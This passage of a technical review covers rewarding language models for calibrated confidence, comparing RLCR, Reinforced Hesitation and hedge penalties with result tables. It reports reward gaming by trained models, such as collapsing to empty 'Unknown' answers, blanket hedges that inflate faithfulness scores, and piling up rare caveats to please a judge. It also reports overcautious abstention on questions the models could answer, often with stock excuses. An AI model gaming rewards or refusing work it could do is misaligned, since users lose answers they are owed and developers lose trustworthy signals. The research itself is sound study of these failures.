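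A developer can choose other weights without losing the guarantee. Equal weight on every threshold gives $f(q)=q$ and $g(q)=q+\ln(1-q)$, a reward that Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid. A wrong answer at 99% confidence then loses 3.6 points, compared with 0.98 under RLCR. The Brier score penalizes overstating and understating confidence by ten percentage points equally, whereas the hybrid penalizes overstating more. A model that can't state exactly the right confidence will therefore tend to understate it under the hybrid. The model will then be somewhat more cautious than the facts justify, which may be acceptable in medicine but would be a nuisance elsewhere.

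### Why a blanket caveat loses

A model that attaches the same caveat to every answer is in effect stating a constant confidence. The three imaginary models described earlier each got the same seven of ten questions right, and the one that stated 70% for every answer had an expected calibration error of zero.

The Brier score distinguishes a model that states 70% on every answer from a better-informed one. The first model's penalty is $0.3^2=0.09$ on each of its seven right answers and $0.7^2=0.49$ on each of its three wrong ones, for a mean of 0.21. The second model states 100% on five answers, all right, and 40% on the other five, two of which are right. Its penalty is zero on each of the first five answers. Among the other five, the penalty is 0.36 on each right answer and 0.16 on each wrong one, so the mean over all ten is 0.12. Both models have the same accuracy and calibration error,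 but under RLCR the second receives an average reward of 0.58 per question and the first receives 0.49.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy explained such differences in 1973 by splitting the Brier score into parts. Group the answers by stated confidence, so that group $k$ has $n_k$ answers with confidence $q_k$, a share $o_k$ of which are right. With $N$ answers in all and an overall accuracy of $o$, the mean Brier score is

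$$\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(q_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k-o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; o(1-o).$$

Reliability measures how far stated confidence is from actual accuracy, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between the groups, so higher is better. The last term depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.21 for all three models.

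| Stated confidence | Expected calibration error | Reliability | Resolution | Mean Brier score | Mean RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| 100% on five, 40% on five | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 100% on five, 80% on five | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The blanket caveat has perfect reliability and no resolution. The model in the last row is badly overconfident on the hard questions but still scores slightly better than the blanket caveat, because its stated confidence at least separates the questions it can answer from the ones it can't. On expected calibration error, the blanket caveat scores better than the model.

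The reward also works on one answer at a time, so the grader doesn't need to compare answers across questions to detect that the model uses the same caveat everywhere. On a question the model always gets right, an attempt that states 100% confidence earns 1.00 and one that states 70% earns 0.91, so GRPO would reinforce the more confident attempt. On a question the model gets right 40% of the time, stating 40% earns 0.09 more on average than stating 70%.

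Scoring stated confidence requires knowing whether each answer is right, and the model needs some way to tell its good answers from its bad ones. If a model is right 70% of the time but can't tell which answers are right, it can do no better than state 70% on every answer, and a blanket caveat is then honest. The scoring rule applies only to the number, so a model could state 100%, add "seek medical advice" in the text, and lose no reward for the caveat.

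## Training runs with calibration rewards

The RLCR reward is correctness minus the Brier score. In theory, a model maximizes this reward by answering as well as it can and stating its confidence honestly. Training may not produce this behavior, because the model starts out overconfident, the number of training steps is limited, and the checker makes mistakes.

### Questions with missing evidence

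Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which usually require facts from two separate paragraphs. Each prompt contained eight paragraphs. A third of the prompts included both relevant paragraphs, a third included only one, and a third included neither, so low confidence was often warranted. After each answer, the model wrote a short analysis of its uncertainty and then a confidence between 0 and 1. A program marked an answer correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

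For comparison, they trained a second copy of the model on correctness alone and asked it to state its confidence only at test time. They repeated the experiment with two other base models. The main test had 1,000 questions, each with both relevant paragraphs included.

| Base model | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, correctness only | ECE, RLCR | Brier score, RLCR | Brier score of a constant confidence |
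|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 61.7% | 61.3% | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.7% | 61.8% | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Accuracy fell by less than a percentage point each time. The first model's calibration error was 0.37 without the calibration term and almost zero with it. The 0.37 matched the share of wrong answers, so the model trained without the term must have stated close to 100% confidence in nearly every answer.

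The last column is calculated from the accuracies. It gives the score of a model that is right as often as the RLCR model but always states its average accuracy as its confidence, which amounts to a blanket caveat. Qwen2.5-7B beat that score by about 0.03, OLMo-2-7B equalled it, and Qwen3-8B did worse. So most of the improvement came from models no longer claiming to be certain, and much less from learning which answers to doubt. The AUROC values, 0.69 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.58 for the other two, also support this.

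The average probability that the correctness-only copy of Qwen2.5-7B gave to the words of its answer separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did (AUROC 0.72), but those probabilities were far too high. A separate 7-billion-parameter classifier, trained to predict whether the answers were right, came close to RLCR on HotpotQA, with a calibration error of 0.07, but it requires running two large models.

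The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When they told the correctness-only model to write one, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Mathematics and generic doubts

The second set of runs used 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. RLCR scored 72.7%, against 72.9% for correctness-only training, and cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. The separate classifier had the same calibration error but was much better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67.

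Damani and colleagues found that the written analyses stayed generic and often had no connection to particular steps of the solution. The reward never scores this text, so a model can learn to give a reasonably calibrated number while still writing empty caveats. The prompt may also have contributed, since the mathematics prompt was shorter and, unlike the HotpotQA prompt, didn't tell the model to avoid generic statements. However, the longer prompt brought no extra benefit in mathematics.

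One version of RLCR added a supervised warm-up before reinforcement learning to improve the analyses. DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, wrote step-by-step checks of 500 solutions, and Qwen learned to imitate them. AUROC rose to 0.78 and accuracy on mathematics held at 72.2%. But accuracy on five other kinds of task fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without the warm-up and 47.8% for the untrained model.

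Most of the apparent forgetting was a formatting habit. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to put numbers there arbitrarily brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

Wang and colleagues designed a different warm-up that uses the model's own solutions. It trains the model's confidence on every solution but its reasoning only on the correct ones, so the model doesn't learn to imitate its own mistakes.

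### Unfamiliar tasks

Calibration was worse on tasks outside the training data. Averaged over six other datasets, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense, the Qwen2.5-7B model trained with RLCR on HotpotQA had a calibration error of 0.21. This was seven times its error on HotpotQA, but about half the untrained model's 0.40 and less than half the correctness-only model's 0.46. The separate classifier reached 0.24. Accuracy was higher with RLCR (56.2%) than with correctness-only training (53.9%).

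These averages hide large differences between datasets. On CommonsenseQA, every method got about 90% of the questions right. The correctness-only model looked well calibrated there only because it always states 85% to 100% confidence.

Damani and colleagues also checked whether the model's confidences in different answers were consistent with each other. They asked each question several times and added up the confidence the model gave to each distinct answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total shouldn't exceed 1. On HotpotQA the totals clustered around 1, but on unfamiliar tasks they were often higher, which means the model was too sure of answers that contradicted each other.

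### Models that learn to give up

Tan and colleagues compared RLCR with rewards that should, in theory, encourage deliberate mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on four datasets and repeated some runs with two other small models. DeepMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems, and HotpotQA-Modified removes two paragraphs at random, relevant or not. The table gives Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy in per cent.

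| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, medium | HotpotQA-Modified, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3 | 53.1 | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Brier score alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Log loss alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness minus the Brier score (RLCR) | 31.2 | 51.1 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 31.9 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
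| Correctness minus log loss | 27.5 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Correctness minus scaled-down log loss | 31.4 | 53.3 | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 31.7 | 33.1 | 61.1 | 40.0 | 19.2 |

With no bonus for correctness, accuracy fell to almost zero on every dataset. The same thing happened when Damani and colleagues took a model that already scored 63.0% on HotpotQA and trained it further on the Brier score alone. The model soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

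Doubling the Brier weight caused a more selective failure. On HotpotQA-Modified, the model lost 16% of its correct answers on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. In percentage points, accuracy fell most on the medium questions, because the model had answered few of the hard ones correctly to begin with. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

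The same reward did almost no harm on BigMath or on ordinary HotpotQA, where accuracy fell from 65.7% to 65.1%. Tan and colleagues don't establish when such a reward will do harm. One possible reason for the difference is that giving up on questions a model always gets wrong doesn't lower its accuracy. If so, the reward would do harm only on datasets with many questions that the model sometimes gets right.

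That doesn't explain DeepMath, where accuracy fell to zero even on easy questions. A model with 53% accuracy there would have earned slightly more than zero by answering and stating its confidence honestly, so the collapse went further than the reward justified. Once giving up earned more than overconfident guessing, the model may have given up on every question, which left no right answers to reinforce.

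In a toy experiment by Damani and colleagues, a model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one. The prompt explicitly offered −1 with zero confidence as an alternative to guessing, which made this route easy to find. With the log-loss reward, the model chose −1 nearly every time, so its calibration was perfect and its accuracy was zero. With RLCR, it kept guessing and reached 34.4% accuracy.

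### Choosing which way to err

Safe rewards can also lower accuracy. Tan and colleagues describe accuracy under their safe rewards as largely similar to accuracy under correctness-only training, but the Brier-log hybrid lost 20 points on DeepMath's easy questions. The hybrid gives little reward for effort on hard problems. A model that has a 30% chance of being right and reports that confidence honestly earns an average reward of 0.05, compared with 0.09 under RLCR. This may have slowed learning on a dataset where the model failed about half the time.

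Safe rewards can lean towards overconfidence or underconfidence, and the hybrid is at the underconfidence end of the range. Suppose the true probability is 70%. RLCR deducts 0.04 points for stating either 50% or 90%. The hybrid deducts 0.05 for stating 50% and 0.13 for stating 90%. Overconfidence-4, one of the rewards designed to lean the other way, deducts 0.024 for stating 50% and 0.018 for stating 90%.

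The trained models mostly followed this order. Correctness-only training produced the most overconfidence, and average confidence relative to accuracy fell as the reward moved towards the hybrid. Qwen3-4B on DeepMath was an exception, which Tan and colleagues attribute to badly formatted answers. A developer can therefore choose which kind of error to discourage more, but the DeepMath result suggests that strongly discouraging overconfidence can slow learning.

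### Penalties for wrong answers

Reinforced Hesitation penalises wrong answers, lets the model abstain without penalty, and doesn't require it to state its confidence. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each penalty.

The first experiments used Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles in which each of five to seven characters either always lies or always tells the truth. With no penalty for wrong answers, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% wrong. Penalties from 1 to 5 cut wrong answers to under 2%, and the models trained with them abstained on 5% to 10% of easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of hard ones. With a penalty of 20, the model abstained on every puzzle.

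In the run with a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80. A developer who had stopped the run then would have concluded that the penalty was far too high, but by step 300 the model was back to abstaining on 10%.

The larger Qwen3.5-4B changed more gradually on difficult competition mathematics. The last column shows how often the model trained without a penalty was right on the problems where each penalised model abstained in at least half of its attempts.

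| Penalty | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Unpenalised model's accuracy on the abstained problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | – |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 41.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 54.8% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 75.2% |

A penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers by 5.2 points and right answers by less than 1 point, although 1.4 points of the improvement came from fewer formatting errors. When the penalty rose from 5 to 10, the model lost almost eight right answers for every wrong one it avoided.

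### Abstaining on answerable questions

The last column of that table shows that models abstain on some questions they could answer. The unpenalised model would have got a third of the abstained problems right with a penalty of 1, and three-quarters with a penalty of 10. The models still tended to abstain on harder problems, since the unpenalised model was right on 88.5% of all problems. Abstaining was also better than answering under each model's own penalty. With a penalty of 10, answering is worthwhile only above a 91% chance of being right, and 75% is well below that. But a reader who could easily check the answers would rather have them.

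The reasons the models gave for abstaining on the logic puzzles were often stock phrases. Of 44 abstentions that Mohamadi and colleagues examined, 59% mentioned effort or time, as in "This is taking too long", and only 14% pointed to a contradiction or other dead end in the reasoning. The decision to abstain was informative, but the stated reasons were similar whether abstaining avoided a mistake or gave up a puzzle that a less cautious model usually solved. In one case, the unpenalised model solved a puzzle every time, while the model with a penalty of 10 abstained on 72% of attempts, including one where it followed the same reasoning and stopped just before the solution.

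Abstention is less useful when the model knows little. With no penalty for wrong answers, Qwen3-1.7B got 50% of a set of medical exam questions right. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers from 50% to 22% but also cut right answers to 32%. With a penalty of 5, the model was right on 87% of the questions it answered, but it answered only 7% of them. With a penalty of 10, it answered almost none, which is reasonable because that penalty justifies answering only at about 91% confidence or higher, and the model is rarely that sure.

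### One model for every penalty

An RLCR model ought to avoid the inconvenience of training a new model for every penalty. A user who considers a wrong answer ten times as bad as a right answer is good could ignore any answer with a stated confidence below 91%. Mohamadi and colleagues tested this on the same mathematics problems.

| Penalty | Required confidence | RLCR with threshold: right / wrong | Reinforced Hesitation: right / wrong |
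|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 87.3% / 7.4% | 87.6% / 6.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 80.9% / 5.8% | 85.8% / 6.1% |
| 5 | 83% | 80.9% / 5.8% | 81.8% / 5.2% |
| 10 | 91% | 42.7% / 2.6% | 62.9% / 2.8% |

RLCR was nearly as good at low penalties but much worse at the highest one. Its results for the 67% and 83% thresholds are almost identical, so the model must have rarely stated a confidence between them. Raising the threshold from 83% to 91% removed nearly half of its right answers. The model seems to have used only a few levels of confidence, which would make precise thresholds impossible even if each level were accurate on average.

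Stating the penalty in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues propose for evaluation, did not work well either. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model with randomly chosen penalties shown in the prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalty, compared with 34 points between the separate models. It behaved much like a model trained on the average penalty but did slightly worse.

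### Keeping calibration away from the answer

RLCR trains both the answer and the confidence with a single reward. Several other designs train them separately, so that a model can't improve its calibration by changing its answer.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) scores a confidence from 0 to 10 using log loss with a capped penalty. It treats accuracy as secondary. Damani and colleagues built a related version for reasoning models, using the Brier score instead. They started from the correctness-trained model and let the calibration reward update only the analysis and the confidence. This prevented the collapse and kept accuracy at 62.0%, with a calibration error of 0.08. But AUROC was only 0.53, so the model mostly learned to state its average accuracy.

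Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, train both parts at once with separate rewards. The correctness reward updates the words of the reasoning, and the calibration reward updates the words that state the confidence. They justify this with an argument about gradients, the directions in which training changes the model. Let $J_{\text{acc}}$ be expected accuracy and $J_{\text{cal}}$ the calibration objective, with loss $\ell$ and average confidence $c$. If $R$ is the correctness of an answer and $\phi$ the confidence attached to it, then

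$$\langle \nabla J_{\text{acc}}, \nabla J_{\text{cal}} \rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi).$$

For an overconfident model, more confidence increases the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to confidence is positive. If right answers also tend to have higher confidence, the covariance between correctness and confidence is positive too. The two gradients then partly oppose each other, because making right answers more likely raises average confidence while calibration training pushes it down.

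This result is weaker than it looks because the calculation holds accuracy fixed when finding the calibration gradient. An overconfident model can also close the gap between its confidence and its accuracy by getting more answers right, which makes the two goals more compatible.

In the paper's tests, Qwen3-8B trained with the separated design still matched the accuracy of correctness-only training and beat RLCR by 4.3%, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. Its calibration error fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128.

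Their calibration target combines whether this answer was right with the share of all sampled answers to the question that were right. The group share is a steadier target, but it is the same for right and wrong answers to one question, so it can't teach the model to tell them apart. Tan and colleagues also point out that the reward uses the absolute distance from the target, which isn't a proper scoring rule. For example, suppose the model is right 70% of the time and the two parts have equal weight. The target is then 0.85 after a right answer and 0.35 after a wrong one. A model that can't tell whether its answer is right does best by stating 85% confidence, even though its accuracy is 70%.

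### Behavioural calibration and reasoning confidence

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained the small Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with proper scoring rules. On BeyondAIME, a hard mathematics test, the log-scale gain in the ratio of accurate to hallucinated answers was 0.806 for their model and 0.207 for GPT-5. On SimpleQA, which they hadn't trained on, the model's calibration error was similar to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its accuracy was much lower.

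They conclude that calibration is a skill that carries over to new subjects and doesn't depend on accuracy. The SimpleQA result is weaker support for this than it seems, because a model that gets nearly every question wrong can have a low calibration error just by always stating low confidence.

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) ask the model to state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. They add two penalties to RLCR. A right answer loses points if the two confidences differ, and a wrong answer loses points for confidence in the reasoning. Their comparison includes a version of Wu and colleagues' method. The Llama model is an 8-billion-parameter version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

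| Training | Maths accuracy: Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-8B | ECE on unfamiliar tasks: Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 56.9% | 66.6% | 59.5% | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Behavioural calibration | 54.8% | 66.0% | – | 0.22 | 0.31 | – |
| RLCR | 54.8% | 66.0% | 52.1% | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| RL-ARC | 56.5% | 66.1% | 56.7% | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

RL-ARC had the lowest calibration error on unfamiliar tasks and lost less accuracy than RLCR, although it still lost almost three points on Llama. Its extra penalties also change what the model should say. If both have weight $\lambda$ and the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence in the answer is

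$$\frac{p}{1+\lambda p(1-p)}.$$

With $\lambda=1$ and $p=0.7$, that is 58%. The reward therefore favours understatement, which would offset the overconfidence that models usually show on unfamiliar tasks.

This can't be the whole explanation. Lee and Lee also trained a version with only the penalty for wrong answers. In theory, a model could avoid that penalty by always stating zero confidence in its reasoning, without changing its confidence in the answer. Yet this version had the lowest error on unfamiliar tasks, 0.15. The model may have learned to lower its confidence in the reasoning and in the answer together.

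The table also shows a larger drop in accuracy from RLCR than Damani and colleagues found. In their tests, accuracy never fell by more than a point on the kind of task used in training, but here it fell by two points on Qwen2.5-7B and seven on Llama. The tests differ, because Lee and Lee include three small sets of competition problems, where a few answers can change the average. But Ma and colleagues also found a drop, so RLCR probably reduces accuracy in some settings.

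### A larger model

Nearly all these runs used models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. *CALIBER*, by Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) at Cohere's research lab, reports the largest run, on models with 7 and 30 billion parameters. The model states one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. The first should match how often its sampled answers to the question are right, and the second should match whether this answer is right. Giving each number its own target avoids the problem with a mixed target.

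On mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model had 52.5% less calibration error than the best method with a single confidence, and its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the best. The 30-billion-parameter model also had the lowest calibration error of the methods compared, but its Brier score and AUROC were competitive rather than the best. So calibration rewards still work at four times the size, though this design's advantage seems smaller. Even 30 billion parameters is modest, and a stronger model might be better at both judging its own answers and exploiting the reward.

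### Imperfect checkers

Every method here depends on the checker marking answers correctly. Damani and colleagues kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers, because errors in checking other kinds of answers can make training unstable. Mohamadi and colleagues found that their checker rejected some correct answers for trivial differences in notation, such as two ways of typesetting the same fraction. With a penalty of 5, these correct answers made up 21% of those it marked wrong.

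A calibration reward trains the model to predict the checker's verdict. If the checker rejects one right answer in ten, a model that is 95% sure of its answer should state 86%. Under Reinforced Hesitation with a penalty of 10, the same model should abstain, because 86% is below the 91% threshold for answering. Checking errors of this kind therefore push models towards unnecessary caution, and the effect grows as the penalty rises.

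The runs also used answers that are easy to check, such as a name, a number, an option letter or the solution to a puzzle. Each stated confidence covers one such answer. In a long medical reply, some claims may be certain and others doubtful, and the reader can't tell which are which from a single confidence score.

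## From a stated number to the wording of an answer

Calibration rewards score a stated number, not the hedges and caveats in a model's prose. They are hard to extend to prose because a scoring rule needs a committed answer, a probability and an outcome, and an open-ended answer may provide none of these. For example, the coverage answer about anaphylaxis commits to no drug and states no probability, and the rubric gives it partial credit instead of marking it right or wrong.

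### When the outcome is a partial score

The conditions that Tan and colleagues set for a safe reward don't cover partial credit. A developer could still try putting a rubric score between 0 and 1 in place of the outcome $a$ in the RLCR reward, $a-(q-a)^2$. The model would then do best to state the score it expects, so the calibration term would still encourage honest reports. But an honest model's expected reward would be

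$$\mathbb{E}[a]-\mathrm{Var}(a),$$

the average score minus its variance. Suppose a committed diagnosis has a 60% chance of full marks and otherwise gets nothing, while a coverage answer always gets 0.4. The rubric alone favours the committed answer by 0.6 to 0.4. With the calibration term, the committed answer earns only 0.36 and the coverage answer still earns 0.4. The term would push the model towards the kind of answer it was supposed to discourage, because a coverage answer's score is so predictable.

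Scoring each sentence separately avoids the partial score. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained two small models to state a confidence from 0 to 10 after every sentence of a long factual answer. A fact-checking model checks each sentence against retrieved evidence, and a reward based on log loss compares the stated confidence with the result. On held-out questions, Llama-3-8B's mean Brier score was 0.060 with this reward and 0.089 with supervised training alone. The confidence reward doesn't penalise a false sentence if the model gives it low confidence, but the researchers also rewarded informativeness, and they found that length and factual accuracy held up. The method works only for sentences that evidence can confirm or refute, which excludes caveats such as "Seek medical advice". It also doesn't score the wording of each sentence.

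Earlier work tried to train the wording. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Band and colleagues used reinforcement learning to calibrate answers that contain phrases such as "I believe" or "I am 70% uncertain". Zhang and colleagues chose numbers instead because such phrases are hard to score automatically. LACIE (2024) used preference training to discourage a model from treating a claim as fact when unsure. Tan and colleagues report that the trained model abstained more when unsure.

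### Whether the wording matches the confidence

Researchers call the match between a model's wording and its own confidence faithful calibration. To measure it, they ask the model the same question many times and take the share of answers consistent with a claim as its confidence in that claim. A judge then rates how decisive the claim sounds, from 0 to 1. For an answer with $N$ claims $A_1,\dots,A_N$, the score is

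$$F = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big|\mathrm{dec}(A_n)-\mathrm{conf}(A_n)\big|.$$

In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to 16 models and ten datasets, giving equal weight to each level of confidence. Unless asked to express doubt, models often sounded almost fully decisive even when very uncertain, and their average scores were about 0.5 or lower. Asking them to express it raised scores by up to 0.2, and the wording of the request made little difference. Only two of the models were reliably more decisive, on average, on datasets where their average confidence was higher.

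Newer models do somewhat better. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, report 0.61 for GPT-5 and 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both with a prompt designed to improve the match.

Those scores look less good next to a simple baseline. If a model's confidence covers the whole scale, always sounding certain earns 0.5, while sounding half-sure of everything earns

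$$1-\int_0^1 |0.5-v|\,dv = 0.75.$$

A blanket hedge would therefore score higher than both GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro without helping the reader decide which answers to check. Averaging only over the range of confidence that a model shows, as the 2026 comparison does, doesn't fix this, because a hedge at the middle of the range scores higher when the range is narrower. A developer who used faithfulness alone as a reward could easily end up training a model to express the same middling confidence in every answer.

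A model might still use hedges consistently in its own way, for example by writing "perhaps" only when it is quite sure. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models. For each phrase a model used, they calculated its average confidence in the sentences containing that phrase. GPT-5's averages predicted its confidence with a mean error of 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on other datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rose only from 0.08 to 0.12, but this is less impressive because its phrases all had similar averages.

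The order of the phrases, from least to most confident, looked fairly stable across datasets for most models. Much of that stability came from counting the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. When that category was excluded, the rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. So whether a model hedges is some indication of its confidence, but its choice of hedge often adds little information. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) points out that people also differ on how much doubt a given hedge conveys.

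### From trained numbers to hedged prose

No study seems to have measured whether training on stated confidence changes how much a model hedges in prose. The closest evidence gives little reason to expect a large effect. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B to state numerical confidence. On school mathematics, GPT-4.1-mini's calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.04, and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. But models trained this way did not reliably improve at choosing which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly, although this seems to require the same self-knowledge. Training on both tasks produced broader gains. Reinforcement learning might generalise better than this supervised training, but Damani and colleagues found generic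 doubts beside fairly well-calibrated numbers, which also suggests that training on stated confidence may have little effect on prose.

Instead of relying on this transfer, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues first train a model with reinforcement learning to give each sentence a number that matches its consistency across repeated answers. The reward also covers correctness and factual calibration, and training gives extra weight to faithful answers when the model predicts their faithfulness accurately. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then rewrites the answer with hedges that fit the numbers.

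| Qwen3-8B, average over ten datasets | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.54 | 55% |
| Fine-tuned on hedged answers | 0.67 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning without the extra weighting | 0.51 | 59% |
| Full method, numbers | 0.83 | 57% |
| Full method, rewritten as hedges | 0.83 | 57% |

The second row is the method from *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), which trains a model on answers hedged to match its sampled confidence. Only the full method scores above the 0.75 that a blanket hedge gets. Human raters also preferred its hedges to those of the fine-tuned model in at least 95% of comparisons for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit to context.

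This is good evidence that a system can turn numbers into suitable wording, but not that the trained model has learned to hedge, since another model writes the hedges. Rewriting also can't correct a bad number. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), which uses a similar method, prompts the rewriting model to preserve the meaning and adjust only the tone. An answer can also be perfectly faithful and still wrong, as when a model recommends an antihistamine for anaphylaxis every time without a hedge.

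### Four ways to grade a caveat

Generic caveats need a different approach, because many of them don't express doubt about any claim. The following designs all modify a lenient checker that gives one point to any answer mentioning adrenaline:

- Commitment first: the answer gets nothing unless it names one drug before any caveat.
- Conditions only: a caveat earns 0.2 if it names a condition that would change the treatment.
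- Paired prompts: doubt about which drug comes first costs 0.2 on this question, which has a settled answer, and earns 0.2 on a near-copy that doesn't.
- Flat penalty: every "may" costs 0.2.

The scores below are an invented illustration, not results from a trained grader.

| Answer | Lenient checker | Commitment first | Conditions only | Paired prompts | Flat penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed and right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
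| Committed and wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, specific caveat | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Coverage answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Requiring commitment is the simplest way to stop rewarding coverage. But it gives the coverage answer the same zero as the dangerous antihistamine answer, so a model that doesn't know the right drug should always guess. Adding a penalty for wrong answers and a neutral score for abstaining would fix that. Requiring commitment also fails on questions whose right answer is a list, such as the possible causes of a vague symptom.

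Crediting only conditions that change the answer is the one design that rewards the glucagon caveat. It doesn't address the coverage answer's main fault, so it has to be combined with a stricter check of the answer itself. A model could also exploit it by listing a dozen rare exceptions, each of which would change the treatment for someone. The judge would need to limit the number of caveats, or weigh how common each condition is against how much the treatment would change. The design also doesn't encourage honest doubt, because "I'm not sure" describes the model's own ignorance and doesn't name a condition.

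Paired prompts do reward doubt when it is warranted. The near-copy might say only that someone feels faint after a bee sting, which could be anaphylaxis or an ordinary faint. A model that hedges on both prompts gains 0.2 on one and loses 0.2 on the other, so it earns nothing overall, and the same is true of a model that sounds certain on both. Because the two prompts are nearly the same, the model can't earn the bonus simply by hedging on every medical question.

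Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA prompts, some of which lacked relevant paragraphs, came close to such pairs. A grader could score the wording of the answers to these prompts instead of a stated number. But whoever writes the pairs decides where doubt is warranted, so the grader would punish a model for admitting that it doesn't know something the writer considers settled.

The flat penalty gives the worst ranking in the table, because the useful glucagon caveat contains "may" twice and the coverage answer contains it only once. Hedging words also have uses other than expressing doubt. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites the linguist George Lakoff's argument that membership of a category can be a matter of degree, which some hedges mark. Deleting "technically" from "a tomato is technically a fruit" removes information about the category, not about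 the speaker's confidence.

### A hedge penalty in training

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a more careful version of the penalty, tested on a 32-billion-parameter model that writes long image captions. A judge compares the caption with a reference, checks each difference against the image, and counts a hedge as an error only where the image supports a definite claim. A separate penalty then multiplies the reward $R$:

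$$R \leftarrow R\cdot\exp\!\big(-c\,\max(0,\,n_{\text{amb}}-n_{\text{free}})\big).$$

Here $n_{\text{amb}}$ is the number of ambiguous phrases, such as "possibly" or "A or B", $n_{\text{free}}$ is an allowance that depends on the caption's length, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty.

This multiplier cut ambiguous phrases from 1.75% to 0.89% of the word count. Hallucinations per caption fell from 1.60 to 1.52, while missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80. The last two changes are small for a test of 160 images, so the penalty roughly halved hedging with little visible harm to the captions. But we can't tell from these figures whether the hedges that disappeared were the empty ones. Captioning is also a favourable case because the judge can look at the image to see whether doubt is warranted, whereas a judge of medical answers has no such direct check.

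### How a flat penalty teaches overconfidence

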